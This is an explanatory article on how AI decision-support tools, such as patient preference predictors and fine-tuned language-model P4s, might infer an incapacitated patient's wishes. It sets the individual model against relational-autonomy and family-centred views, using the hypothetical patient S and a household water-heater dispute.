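# Individual and Relational Preference Inference in AI Decision-Support Systems

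## Whose preferences a decision-support system can model

A decision-support system is software that advises people who must make a decision, without making it for them. Some of these systems base their advice on what a person wants. Often the person cannot say or has never said, so the software estimates it from their choices, words or records, or from their resemblance to other people, which researchers call preference inference. The system's builders must decide whether to estimate one person's preferences or those of a family or a wider community. Most of the writing on this question comes from medicine, because doctors often treat patients who cannot decide for themselves. According to Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, between a quarter and a third of hospitalised adults are in this position when key decisions are due.

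### The case of S

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, describe one such patient, S, a married 26-year-old who collapses at home in cardiac arrest. She survives, but lack of oxygen has badly damaged her brain, and after six months of hospital care and rehabilitation she has hardly recovered. She is diagnosed with a persistent vegetative state, in which a patient has periods of wakefulness but shows no sign of awareness. She depends on artificial nutrition and hydration, and the health professionals discuss with her family whether to continue it or to stop and allow her to die. S left no instructions, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about what she would have wanted. Earp and colleagues modelled her loosely on Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman whose husband and parents fought over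 the same question.

S could have prepared for this by writing an advance directive, which records the treatment a person wants if they later become unable to decide. A directive can also name who should decide for them. Most people never write one, and many directives are too vague to help or deal with a different situation. Without a usable directive, a surrogate, usually a relative, decides for the patient. Some patients choose their surrogate in advance. For the rest, the law in many places ranks relatives in order of priority.

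The surrogate then needs a standard to decide by. Under substituted judgment, the surrogate should choose what the patient would have chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* traces this standard to respect for autonomy, because when a patient can no longer decide, others can still respect her by reconstructing the decision she would have made. Under the best-interests standard, the surrogate should choose what is best for the patient, all things considered. If S would have wanted tube feeding on religious grounds, but her doctors could see no benefit to her in another year of it, substituted judgment would favour feeding and the best-interests standard might not. The standards still overlap. As Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated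 Patients?*, what a person wants is usually good evidence of what is good for them, so a patient's preferences matter under both.

Funer and Hempeler set out the usual order of priority for surrogates, who should first follow what the patient expressed in a directive or in conversation about future care. Failing that, they should work out what she would presumably want from her values, her earlier choices and her remarks on related subjects. They should rely on her best interests only if she was never able to decide, or if nobody knows anything about her values.

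S left no directive, but several people knew her well, so her case calls for substituted judgment. Her husband and parents have a factual disagreement about what she would have wanted, and nobody in the story claims that the decision belongs to the family regardless. The case therefore rests on the assumption that S's preferences are the ones that count, as does much of the literature on prediction.

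### Two proposed tools

Funer and Hempeler cite a systematic review in which surrogates misjudged their relative's wishes in about a third of hypothetical cases. Researchers have proposed software to predict these wishes more accurately.

The patient preference predictor (PPP), which Annette Rid and David Wendler set out in detail in 2014, would predict a patient's treatment choice from the choices of demographically similar people. Its builders would survey a large sample of the public about hypothetical medical situations and correlate the answers with characteristics such as age, gender, marital status and religion. The personalised patient preference predictor (P4), which Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024, would predict the choice using a language model with extra training on the patient's own emails, posts, medical records or questionnaire answers.

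In a thought experiment, Earp and colleagues apply both tools to S. The PPP might show that most young women of her background would refuse continued tube feeding, but the P4 might show, from her own writing, that S would want it. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, say they have not yet completed and formally tested a prototype of their own, though another group has built a preliminary one along similar lines.

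Funer and Hempeler report that Rid and Wendler considered three uses for the PPP's prediction, each giving it a different weight. It could aid discussion between clinicians and surrogates. It could be a weak default, which stands unless a surrogate objects. Or it could be a strong default, which stands unless there is a compelling reason to think that the prediction contradicts the patient's values. The strong default is "support" only in a loose sense. In all three uses, the software estimates only what S wanted.

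### Four senses of "relational"

Some commentators object that AI decision-support systems leave out the relational side of deciding for someone else. This objection is hard to assess because "relational" can mean at least four things, and a system can be relational in one sense but not in another.

A preference can be relational in its content. S might have wanted to be kept alive for her parents' sake, or to have the feeding stopped so that her husband would not spend his thirties at her bedside. These are other-regarding preferences, meaning her own preferences about how things go for someone else. A self-regarding preference concerns her own life and body, leaving aside effects on others. *New perspectives on substituted relational autonomy for shared decision-making in critical care* lists adapting one's preferences to the needs of loved ones as a mark of a relational model of autonomy.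 But an individual model can easily accommodate such preferences. Earp and colleagues cite J. T. Berger's observation that concern for the family's well-being is typically a major factor in what people want for themselves. If S wrote to friends about her fear of becoming a burden, a P4 that had learned from those messages could reflect that fear.

"Relational" can also describe how a preference was formed. According to *Some Unresolved Ethical Challenges in Healthcare Decision-Making*, relational accounts of autonomy treat family and community as key to how people gain their values and life plans. Suppose S's parents brought her up to believe that nobody should withhold food from the sick. Her wish to be fed would then come from them, even if it concerned only her own body. Nearly everyone's preferences come from other people to some degree, so a designer cannot decide whom to model on this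 basis alone.

People also have process preferences, which are preferences about how a decision is made and who makes it. S might have had no view on tube feeding but a firm view that her husband and parents should settle the matter together. Or she might have wanted her mother kept out of it. *Relational autonomy in end-of-life care ethics* describes the usual situation as a triad of patient, doctor and family, in which relatives who know the patient well can help her to exercise her autonomy. The P4, as proposed, would cover some process preferences. Earp and colleagues want it to predict how much family involvement S would have wanted, and whether she would have cared more about that than about which treatment she got.

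The last sense concerns the deciding unit, the person or group whose decision others should treat as authoritative. *Translation of bioethics across cultural borders*, an article on palliative care in mainland China, quotes the philosopher Ruiping Fan, who holds that under Confucian familism the family is "the ultimately autonomous unit of decision-making". Familism is the view that the family has decision-making authority of its own, beyond any that the patient delegates to it. If S's family were the deciding unit, her relatives would ask what the family ought to do, and what S would have wanted would be only part of the answer. Someone would also have to say who belongs to the family, and S's husband and her parents might disagree about that.

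The process and the deciding unit are easy to confuse, since either can lead to the relatives making the decision together. Earp and colleagues distinguish the reasons for involving them. One reason is that the patient wanted her family involved, and another is that relatives have an independent claim over her treatment, a belief they note is contrary to the law in many jurisdictions. The difference would matter if S had written a letter, while well, saying that her family was to have no part in the decision. If the relatives were deciding only because she wanted them to, the letter would end their role. If the family had its own authority, the letter would be one member's opinion, which the others could weigh and perhaps set aside.

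*Patients' preference approach to overcome the moral implications of family-centred decisions*, a paper on Saudi hospitals, proposes an arrangement that is relational in process only. Clinicians would keep checking how far each patient wants relatives involved, and the patient could authorise people she trusts to decide for her if her condition required it. The family may make every decision, but only with authority the patient gave it.

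Other combinations are possible. A P4 might correctly predict that S would refuse feeding to spare her husband, without anyone having spoken to him. That prediction would be relational in content, but the process and the deciding unit would still be individual. A family might also claim full authority over its members' medical care and, by custom, always give a sick member the treatment she wanted for herself. The family would then be the deciding unit, though the preference it acts on may concern only her own interests.

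### Group data and group authority

Although a PPP works from facts about groups, it is not a communal alternative to the P4. Suppose 80 per cent of surveyed women who resemble S say they would refuse tube feeding in her condition. The PPP would then estimate the chance that S would refuse at about 80 per cent. Each of those women answered for herself. None of them was asked what should happen to S, and none has a say in it. They are also not a community in any ordinary sense, since all they need have in common is an age bracket, an insurance status and a few other recorded characteristics.

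If 80 out of 100 members of S's congregation voted to stop her feeding, and everyone accepted the congregation's right to decide, the vote would settle the matter. The survey result is also 80 per cent, but it is only evidence about S. Funer and Hempeler, drawing on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, make a related distinction between predictions and directives. On this account, an advance directive is an act of choice as well as evidence of what someone would choose. If S had left a clear directive asking for feeding, the survey result would no longer matter much, because it was only a way of guessing at a choice she had already made.

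The characteristics that go into a PPP include marital status, so the fact that S is married could shift the prediction, but her husband's own wishes would not be an input.

Critics of the PPP do object to its use of groups. In their review of the arguments, Refolo and colleagues found the objection that assumptions based on group membership fail to capture individual complexity. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German anaesthesiologists and internists, adds that such predictions have limits for patients with untypical preferences and for those poorly represented in the training data, for instance because of migration or culture. These are good objections, but they concern the risk that the PPP may get S's preferences wrong, and better data about S would partly meet them. Somebody who thinks the family should decide would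 still object even if the PPP were right every time.

Data from S's own relatives do not change this. In one version of the P4, people close to the patient answer questions about what she would probably want, and the algorithm weighs their answers along with its other data. S's husband and parents would then be giving evidence about her. They might well also make the decision as her surrogates, but their authority to do so would come from the law or from S, not from the software.

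### Three positions

Some people want the system to estimate what the individual patient would choose, including her concern for others because it is hers. Others want it to model her within her relationships, so that the decision remains hers but the system takes account of the people with whom she forms her views and makes her choices. A third group sees the family or community as the decision-maker and wants the system to inform the group's decision, with the patient's wishes as one consideration.

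All of these people can agree that S cared about her family and that her family shaped her, but they disagree about what role her relatives should have in the decision and whether that role depends on her permission.

### Several people in one household

The question also comes up at home, usually with lower stakes and with everyone able to speak. In *You Can't Just Automate It*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 Taiwanese families about their energy use. In one family, the father, an engineer whom the researchers call Brandon, caps the water heater at 42°C because he thinks it wasteful to heat water further and then mix it with cold. His wife, Ashley, finds 42°C cold and raises it to 50°C in winter, but he turns it back down. She told the researchers that he does not respect the temperature she wants, and that she eventually gave in and got used to adjusting the water herself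 before a shower.

If a smart heater had to infer a single preference for the household from its past settings, those settings would include 42 on some occasions and 50 on others, as if one person kept changing their mind. Brandon would think the midpoint, 46, wasteful, and Ashley might still find it too cool. Hong and colleagues criticise smart-home systems that encode a single set of preferences because they give people who disagree almost no way to address the disagreement. In the families they studied, fathers more often configured the technology and mothers more often adjusted it when circumstances changed, so the encoded preferences may just be those of whoever installed the device.

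*Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a robot system designed to handle conflicts between users' preferences. Each user can be for, against or neutral towards each option. The software first checks whether the users' preferences conflict, and if they do, an algorithm selects between them. The system therefore needs an aggregation rule, which turns several people's preferences into one ranking or choice. A P4 for S doesn't need one because it estimates one person's preferences, but a system that served her family as the deciding unit probably would.

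The comparison with S is limited because Brandon and Ashley have the same kind of stake in the water, which both have to wash in, while the feeding tube sustains only S. Even in a shared home, though, some people want sole control over certain choices. In the co-design workshops for *Plural Voices, Single Agent* (2025), a project on home assistants for several users, one participant asked for a way to lock their settings so that their sister could not change them.

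## The case for modelling the individual

People who take the first position want a decision-support system to estimate what S herself would have chosen. Most defend this by appealing to autonomy, a person's ability to govern her own life.

### What makes a choice a person's own

The best-known account of autonomy in medical ethics comes from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* first appeared in 1979. They hold that a person acts autonomously if she acts intentionally, understands what she is doing, and is free from controlling influences. Understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, so they require only a substantial amount of each. A woman who agrees to an operation after a fair explanation meets these conditions, unless she agrees because her brother has threatened to throw her out of the house. Other people can inform her choice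 or interfere with it, but it can be fully autonomous without their involvement.

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin asked which of a person's desires are really hers. In a 1971 paper, Frankfurt compared addicts who crave the same drug. One hates his craving and does not want to act on it, while another is glad to have it. When the first takes the drug, he acts on a desire he rejects. Dworkin similarly defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's deeper values. Philosophers call these endorsement theories. On such a theory, S's belief that nobody should withhold food from the sick could be her own even though she got it from her parents, as long as she would stand by it on reflection and nobody had manipulated that reflection.

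### From former autonomy to prediction

S can no longer reflect on anything, so her doctors need an argument that takes them from the autonomy she used to have to the way they should treat her now. Annoni, in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, summarises his objections to the usual argument. In a longer paper he broke it into five steps, which Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, quote in their reply. Applied to S, the steps are roughly these:

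1. Through substituted judgment, surrogates can respect S's autonomy even though she cannot decide.
2. Respecting her autonomy means choosing what she would choose.
3. To choose what she would choose, they have to find out which treatment she would prefer.
4. They can find this out with a P4.
5. Therefore, they can respect her autonomy by using a P4.

Her relatives appear in the argument only as the people who carry out her choice. If they wanted something different for her, that would not be a reason to do it under any of the five steps.

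Earp and colleagues accept a modified form of this argument. They think that choosing what S would have chosen is one of several ways to respect her, and they speak of her former autonomy because she has none now. They claim that once S cannot choose, a decision based on the values she held before then respects her more than one based solely on other people's view of her best interests. This claim is easier to defend because a prediction need not be as good as S's own choice, only better than whatever else her family could go on.

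### How the PPP would work

*Treatment Decision Making for Incapacitated Patients* (Rid and Wendler, 2014) describes the planned survey behind the PPP, which would have between 110 and 130 questions. About 83 would concern the respondent, and only 13 of those would cover standard facts such as age, income and marital status. The others would cover health and mood, religious and political views, attitudes to death, valued activities, and experience of hospitals. Six more would cover general goals for care, and the rest would cover treatment.

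Some older questionnaires asked whether respondents would want a particular treatment, such as gallbladder surgery, if they had a particular illness, such as Alzheimer's disease. These questions could leave out what would happen after the operation. Rid and Wendler preferred to describe a treatment by its burden, its likely outcome, the chance of that outcome and how long it would last. They would also state how impaired the patient was before treatment, because a confused patient may find the same treatment harder to bear. For a case like S's, a respondent might have to imagine being in a vegetative state and receiving a low-burden treatment with a minimal chance of reaching a fair condition.

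A statistical model would then link respondents' answers about treatment to their answers about themselves. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, gives a toy example. The patient is a 34-year-old unmarried man with a college degree. Among such men, 90 per cent prefer one treatment, 8 per cent the other and 2 per cent are indifferent. The simplest PPP would predict, with 90 per cent confidence, that he prefers the first treatment. Doctors would still have to decide how much confidence is enough to act on. Rid and Wendler would use the tool only when both the patient's wishes and the clinically best treatment were unclear.

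The planned survey covers much more than demographics, so a PPP could in principle take account of a patient's values. But S can no longer fill in a questionnaire about death. Unless her relatives could answer for her, the model might have little information about her beyond her recorded characteristics.

### How the P4 would work

The P4 is meant to draw on material from the patient herself, and Earp and colleagues listed five kinds of input in their 2024 proposal. The first is what she has written, such as emails and blog posts, and records of what she has done, such as earlier treatment decisions. With her permission, doctors could also record and transcribe their conversations with her. The second is her answers, given while she was well, to questions about hypothetical treatments. The third comes from choice experiments, perhaps in the form of a phone game, in which she repeatedly gives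 up some of one thing she values to get more of another. Her choices might reveal priorities she could not have described. The fourth is what relatives and friends think she would want. The fifth combines any of these with a base model already trained on population data, which could include the PPP survey. At 26, S would probably have left plenty of messages but no game scores or questionnaire answers.

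The developers would start with a general language model, which has learned from a huge body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. They would then fine-tune it, which means training it further on S's material. Earp and colleagues describe fine-tuning as affecting the last few layers of the network, so the model keeps its general command of language while its output shifts towards the patterns in her material. If the developers thought her health records more relevant than her shopping history, they could train the model on the records more times.

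S's family or doctors could then question the model about her situation. Earp and colleagues want it to predict her preferred treatment and her preferences about the process, such as how far to involve her family. They also want it to predict how certain she would be of these preferences and how strongly she would hold them. It might predict that S would lean towards continued feeding without being sure, but would feel strongly that her husband and parents should decide together.

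A language model can present a guess about a patient's preference in the same confident tone it would use for one she had stated outright. Families might then rely on the P4 too heavily, so Earp and colleagues suggest that developers find a way for it to calculate and report its confidence.

They expect the P4 to have three main advantages over the PPP. Its predictions should be more accurate, especially for people who are unlike others of their age and background. It should also handle situations that no survey covered, because a person's writing may reveal a pattern in what she cares about that applies to new cases. Their central claim is that the P4 is less open to the objection that it fails to respect a patient's autonomy, because it uses material specific to her.

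### What developers have built

In 2024 this was all hypothetical. Earp and colleagues could point to a language model that three of them had helped fine-tune on their own publications, and another based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings. Both imitated the writers' arguments well, but neither dealt with medical choices.

Two critics of the proposal, Starke and Jox, have since built a preliminary predictor with colleagues, using somewhat different machine-learning methods. In their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues report that this predictor did at least as well as human surrogates are typically estimated to do. They also cite a project by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind, who gave language models transcripts of long interviews with 1,052 people and had the models answer survey questions as those people would. They imagine a similar interview about medical values.

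The National University of Singapore has its own early prototype. It takes a person through a series of scenarios to learn how they rank longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others. It then suggests a treatment in a new scenario, shows which values led to the suggestion, and points out inconsistencies. *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the university's undated project page, reports that the prototype agreed with participants 86.7 per cent of the time, but does not give the number of participants. Unlike S, the people who use this tool can still reply, so they can object if they disagree with it.

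### Group statistics as evidence

The oldest objections concern step 2 of the argument, particularly whether correctly guessing S's choice is enough to respect her. Sharadin illustrates this with a legal puzzle. A blue bus hits Jane's car. The Blue Bus Company runs 99 per cent of the blue buses in her city, and the Red Bus Company runs the rest. A somewhat reliable witness says it was a Red Bus Company bus. The Blue Bus Company is still probably responsible, and probability is supposed to be enough in a civil case. Yet the great majority of American courts would not hold it liable, and legal scholars generally want some evidence about the particular bus.

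Sharadin then imagines a hospital using a PPP in a way nobody has proposed. A patient has written a directive refusing extensive palliative care in exactly her present condition. The hospital provides it anyway, because 99.94 per cent of people like her prefer it and the ethics board thinks she was wrong about her own preferences. She seems to have a complaint, but Sharadin finds it hard to say what it is. People do sometimes misjudge what they want, so if the percentage is high enough, the board's decision may be more likely than her directive to match what she wants. He concludes only that anyone who thinks bare statistics are inadequate in court should have the same worry about the PPP.

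A simpler explanation for her complaint may be that the board overruled her decision, which would be just as objectionable if the board had relied on a perceptive aunt. S made no decision about tube feeding, so using a PPP would not overrule her.

Defenders of the PPP also point out that a court presumes the defendant is not liable, and bare statistics may be too weak to overturn that presumption. Medical decisions often involve no such presumption. For example, doctors may have no standard answer when a patient with moderate Alzheimer's disease needs a ventilator to survive pneumonia. Relatives could still explain how she differed from similar patients, at least if doctors used the PPP as a discussion aid or a weak default. If a patient has no relatives and left no sign of her views, statistics may be the only evidence of her wishes.

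John (2018), in *Messy autonomy*, shares the unease about using PPPs in life-or-death cases. Earp and colleagues attribute to him a strong version of the autonomy objection, which holds that a decision for a patient should draw only on reasons, values and evidence that she would have taken into account herself. Suppose S's age and religion both help predict her choice. She might have seen her faith as a reason to accept feeding and thought her age irrelevant. On this view, her surrogates should not rely on her age.

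The usual reply is that her age is offered as evidence of what she would want, not as a reason to feed her. Earp and colleagues add that critics do not hold relatives to this standard. If S had recently told her husband that she would want to be fed, few people would accuse him of disrespect for reporting it without knowing her reasons. But this comparison supports the P4 more than the PPP, because the husband is repeating something S said rather than inferring her wishes from her age bracket.

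Some patients care how others work out their wishes. S might have hated the idea of software inferring hers from her demographic group or her social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the tool or rule out certain data, but this protects only those who think to do so while they are well.

Sharadin (2019), in *Should Aggregate Patient Preference Data Be Used to Make Decisions*, raises the separate difficulty that designers have to choose which facts go into a model and how much each should count, and more than one choice may be reasonable. If two reasonable models made different predictions about S, her treatment could depend on which one the hospital had bought. The P4 has a similar problem because its developers decide how many times to train it on each kind of record.

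### Whether autonomy outlasts capacity

Annoni objects to step 1, and better data would not resolve his objection. He thinks surrogates cannot respect a patient's autonomy by giving her the right treatment, because autonomy concerns the decisions she makes herself. According to Earp and colleagues, he would require explicit, specific consent from the patient in person. He argues that any looser standard would have to apply to competent patients too. A doctor could then secretly give a competent patient a placebo, on the reasonable assumption that she would want it, and claim to have respected her autonomy.

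Earp and colleagues reply that respect requires different things in different circumstances. A competent patient can make her own choice, so deceiving her undermines that choice even if the doctor has guessed her values correctly. S cannot choose, so there is no present choice to undermine. They add that Annoni's standard would rule out practices that most bioethicists accept, including advance directives, broad consent to research on stored tissue, emergency treatment of unconscious patients, and repeat prescriptions.

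The answer to the placebo case is convincing. The list of practices is weaker support for the P4, because patients have normally agreed to something earlier in the cases of directives, stored tissue and prescriptions. Emergency treatment is closer to S's situation, but doctors can justify it by the patient's interests without appealing to her autonomy.

Annoni thinks a P4 could honour a patient's identity and ease the burden of the decision on her surrogates, and he does not oppose building one. The dispute could still affect S, because her doctors would need a strong reason to go against a prediction that carries the authority of her former autonomy. If following the prediction is instead a way of honouring who she was, they might more easily set it aside when they thought feeding was bad for her.

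### Predictions and decisions

Funer and Hempeler accept that a prediction can help when there is nothing better, but they object to giving it the standing of a directive for two reasons. First, a directive records a preference that the patient formed and stated, while even a very accurate prediction only infers one. Second, building on Buchanan and Brock's point that a directive is an act of choice, they argue that evidence of what someone prefers carries less moral weight than her deliberate decision. People often prefer something and then decide against it after thinking it over.

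They therefore want at least as much effort to go into digital tools that help people plan their care and write directives. Earp and colleagues agree that a directive should take priority over a prediction, but in their 2026 reply they say that decades of effort have done little to increase the number of directives. They also cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning influences medical decisions at the end of life. Funer and Hempeler acknowledge the mixed record, which they link to low uptake, poor timing and shallow reflection, but think better tools could help.

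Two other commentators, Ballantyne and Style, suggest combining the approaches by having a P4 draft a directive that the person corrects and approves while she still can. If S had read and signed such a draft, it would have been her decision. She signed nothing, so in her case this objection shows only that a prediction would be second best.

### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a P4 should match what the patient would have chosen, and should do so on the basis of the patient's own values instead of population statistics. Marchegiani thinks it can do both only if the patient's messages and records already contain relevant evidence, such as a remark about life support or about what the patient's religion requires.

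If they do, Marchegiani thinks the family should see that evidence directly. Fine-tuning strips out who S was talking to, when, and whether she was joking. Developers could give extra weight to important material, but they would first need to know which material is important, and they could then show it to the family.

The P4 will produce an answer even without relevant evidence. The answer may sound like S, but its content will come from general patterns in the base model. Marchegiani imagines a model that has learned a correlation between refusing life support and a taste for Chinese food and horror films. If it used S's takeaway orders to predict that she would refuse feeding, it would be doing what a PPP does, except that her family might think the answer reflected her values. Starke and Jox similarly worried that the base model's views would appear in the answers. Earp and colleagues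 replied that developers can adjust how strongly fine-tuning changes a model, and that only testing will show how well this works.

Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search S's messages and records for passages that bear on the decision and return them word for word, with their date, source and context, sorted into those for and against the treatment. S's relatives and doctors would then interpret them. They might not agree, since her husband and her parents could each find messages that support their view.

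The dilemma is strongest when the evidence is either plainly there or plainly missing. But S might have written hundreds of messages about her independence, her faith and her grandmother's care home without ever mentioning life support. No single message would show what she wanted, and there might be too many for her family to weigh. The P4 could help here if, as its designers hope, it can find the general pattern in a person's preferences. Nobody has yet shown that fine-tuning does this reliably for medical choices. Marchegiani points out that the interview project is poor evidence for it, because the researchers put each transcript into the model's prompt rather than fine-tuning on it.

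Earp and colleagues also want a P4 to give the grounds for its predictions. In one of their examples, it cites an old email in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as a friend's father had been after a stroke. His family could then read the email themselves, which is most of what Marchegiani asks for.

### Her likely choice or her values

"What S would have chosen" can mean two things. Schwan, another respondent to the 2024 proposal, asked whether a P4 should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values and commitments. Earp and colleagues now favour the second. They give the example of an unconscious patient who needs intravenous drugs but, while she could still decide, would have refused them because of a morbid fear of needles. A prediction that she would refuse might be accurate, but they think her doctors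 should not act on it, because her own values did not support that choice. They would treat choices caused by weakness of will or passing moods in the same way.

This fits the endorsement theories. The patient resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict, since she is moved by a fear she would rather not have. But predictions about values are harder to check than predictions about choices. Developers can compare a predicted choice with what people say they would choose, although *Improving Medical Decisions for Incapacitated Persons* (Kim, 2014) puts the reliability of such stated preferences at only 60 to 80 per cent. They cannot check a prediction about values this way if some of the answers come from fear.

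Somebody also has to decide which motives count as values. If S dreaded depending on others, one reader of her messages might see a phobia and another a conviction about how to live. If she were awake and competent, her doctors would have to accept her refusal either way. Because she is not, a doctor who wants to continue feeding could dismiss a predicted refusal as fear, and the prediction would then protect her much less.

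### Predictions as evidence of best interests

Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, propose a use for predictors that avoids much of this dispute. They grant, for the sake of argument, an extreme version of the objection to impersonal data. Even then, doctors would have to make decisions under the best-interests standard, as they often do in intensive care. Weissglass and colleagues argue that predictors could make those decisions more accurate, more consistent and faster.

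If most people would find a treatment not worth its burdens, that is some evidence that it would be bad for a patient whose own views nobody knows. Her doctors could weigh this evidence against everything else they knew about her condition, without claiming that she would have agreed with the majority. Weissglass and colleagues see this as a relatively uncontroversial setting in which developers could test how well the technology works.

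### Concern for other people

None of these designs requires S to be selfish. Berger, whom Earp and colleagues cite on patients' concern for their families, also noted in 2005 that a patient's wishes and her family's welfare may seldom conflict deeply, even in a society as individualistic as the United States. If S would have wanted the feeding stopped for her husband's sake, the argument from her former autonomy still applies, because the treatment is hers. That argument gives his welfare as much weight as she would have given it, so if she would have ignored it, her surrogates should too.

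The PPP as planned would be poor at showing when a patient's choice reflects concern for her family. Rid and Wendler's six general goals are all about the patient, covering the length and quality of life, pain, awareness and how much treatment to accept. Their treatment scenarios describe the burden on her but not on her family. If a respondent refused a treatment because she was thinking of her children, the model would count her refusal, but the survey would not show her reason. A P4 might find that reason in her messages, and the NUS prototype includes a direct question about the burden on others.

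The individual model can also include process preferences, though the predicted treatment may then matter little. If S cared far more about her family deciding together than about which treatment she got, respecting her would mean letting them decide. They could treat the prediction about feeding as information, or ignore it if she would have wanted that. The case is harder if she also had a firm wish to be fed and her family was inclined to stop. Her surrogates would then need the P4's estimate of how strong each preference was to judge which mattered more to her.

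## The case from relational autonomy

People who take the second position agree that S's treatment should reflect what S cared about, but they object to treating her preferences as facts about her alone, which software could infer from her messages without people talking to each other. Their view draws on relational autonomy, a family of theories according to which social relationships cause, or partly constitute, a person's ability to govern her own life.

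### Autonomy without self-sufficiency

Feminist philosophers developed these theories, although many early feminist writers had distrusted the idea of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that these writers associated it with the self-made man who depends on nobody. By that standard, a woman who built her life around her family would count as less autonomous just because she valued other people.

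In *Reconceiving Autonomy*, Nedelsky (1989) proposed keeping the value of autonomy but dropping the individualism that liberal theory had attached to it. She argued that relationships with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones are what enable people to be autonomous. In 2000 Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar edited *Relational Autonomy*, a collection of essays that became the standard reference for the approach.

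Relational theories still define autonomy as self-government. Baumann (2008) points out that the philosophers who called for a relational account rejected only the assumption that governing oneself requires independence from others. S could have been fully autonomous while living with her husband, calling her parents every day and caring a great deal about what they all thought.

### One patient, several verdicts

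The differences between the theories are clearer with a patient who, unlike S, can answer questions. Suppose Ruth has fibroids, and her surgeon offers two reasonable treatments, an operation or long-term tablets. Ruth understands both. She tells the surgeon that her husband will choose, that he always does, and that she is happy with this. Ruth resembles the philosopher Thomas Hill's fictional Deferential Wife, who quite willingly buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and counts her own friendships as insignificant by comparison.

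Relational claims about Ruth can be causal or constitutive. A causal claim is that her upbringing and marriage have strengthened or weakened her ability to think for herself, and that her autonomy depends on how well she can do that now. A constitutive claim makes relationships or social conditions part of the definition of autonomy. On some constitutive theories, two women with identical minds could differ in autonomy because only one of them could overrule her husband.

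The theories also differ on whether a choice can fail to be autonomous because of its content. On a procedural theory, any choice is autonomous if the person has reflected on it in the right way. Marilyn Friedman would ask whether Ruth has thought about her wish to defer and whether it expresses what she really cares about, perhaps her idea of a good marriage. If so, her choice meets the threshold for autonomy, though Friedman thinks a woman who rejected norms of deference altogether would be more autonomous.

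John Christman's procedural test depends on how Ruth would react if she considered how she came to defer, from watching her mother do it and hearing her church praise it. If she would judge the habit harshly or recoil from it, she is alienated from it and the wish is not authentically hers. Otherwise, it is hers. Paul Benson objects that people can absorb some norms too deeply for this test to detect. He describes a talented 18-year-old student who spends a great deal of time and money on her appearance because she has absorbed the idea that her worth depends on it. She might not mind even if she saw exactly how she had acquired the idea. She would then pass the test, even though her wish looks like an adaptive preference, one formed by adjusting to unjust or restricted circumstances.

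Benson and others therefore add a condition about how a person regards herself. In another of his examples, a doctor treats his excitable, passionate wife as mentally unstable. She trusts him and the medical establishment behind him, and loses confidence in herself. Her reasoning is intact, but Benson thinks she lacks autonomy because she no longer feels fit to answer for her own conduct. Philosophers call such theories weakly substantive because they require certain attitudes towards oneself without ruling out any particular choice. On this account, the surgeon needs to know why Ruth defers. If she says her husband is a nurse and she hates thinking about operations, she may still have a good opinion of her own judgement. There is more cause for concern if she says she would only get it wrong.

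Andrea Westlund considers a person self-governing if she holds herself answerable to other people for the commitments that guide her. She imagines two fundamentalist women who both accept a subordinate position. One will respond to an outsider's criticism, even though it does not persuade her, and the other will not. Westlund counts only the first as self-governing. To apply this test, the surgeon could ask Ruth why her husband should decide about her body. Ruth could give any reason, as long as it was her own and she was ready to defend it.

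Strongly substantive theories restrict the content of autonomous choices. Hill thought the Deferential Wife failed to respect herself as a moral equal, and on these theories her preference for subservience cannot be autonomous, however carefully she formed it. The theories are hard to apply to a single operation because many people let someone they trust decide for them without being servile, so the surgeon would have to judge the marriage as a whole.

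Marina Oshana, who set out her account in 1998 and developed it in a 2006 book, would judge Ruth's autonomy by the power Ruth actually has. In her account, an autonomous person has real control over the important parts of her life, whatever she thinks about her situation. Oshana says the Deferential Wife lacks autonomy because she is subservient, not because she wants to be. If Ruth could change her mind and have the operation her husband opposed, her deference would be little threat to her autonomy. But if he controls the money and she could not get to the hospital without his permission, she lacks autonomy even if she never wants to go.

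These differences lead theorists to opposite conclusions about real controversies. *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* describes Oshana's example of a woman under Taliban rule who is not allowed to support herself, travel without a male relative or have custody of her children. Oshana concludes that the woman is not autonomous even if she endorses this life. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* notes that Westlund considered the same woman and reached a conflicting conclusion.

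In 2014 Mackenzie suggested that the theorists were describing different dimensions of autonomy. Self-determination is having the opportunities to make and carry out important decisions, which was Oshana's concern. Self-governance is having the skills to do so, as the procedural theorists require. Self-authorisation is regarding oneself as entitled to decide, which is closest to the views of Westlund and Benson. Ruth might have every opportunity and plenty of skill but think it was not her place to choose. These distinctions are useful to a surgeon because each deficit calls for different help. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it remains unclear whether a person needs all three to be autonomous.

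This debate is about whether Ruth is autonomous. Her husband matters because he may support or undermine her self-government, but none of these theories gives him authority of his own over her surgery. Under familism, the family does have such authority, which conflicts especially strongly with some relational theories. On Oshana's account, a husband having the final say over his wife's body would be strong evidence that she was not autonomous.

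### Whether the theory tells people how to live

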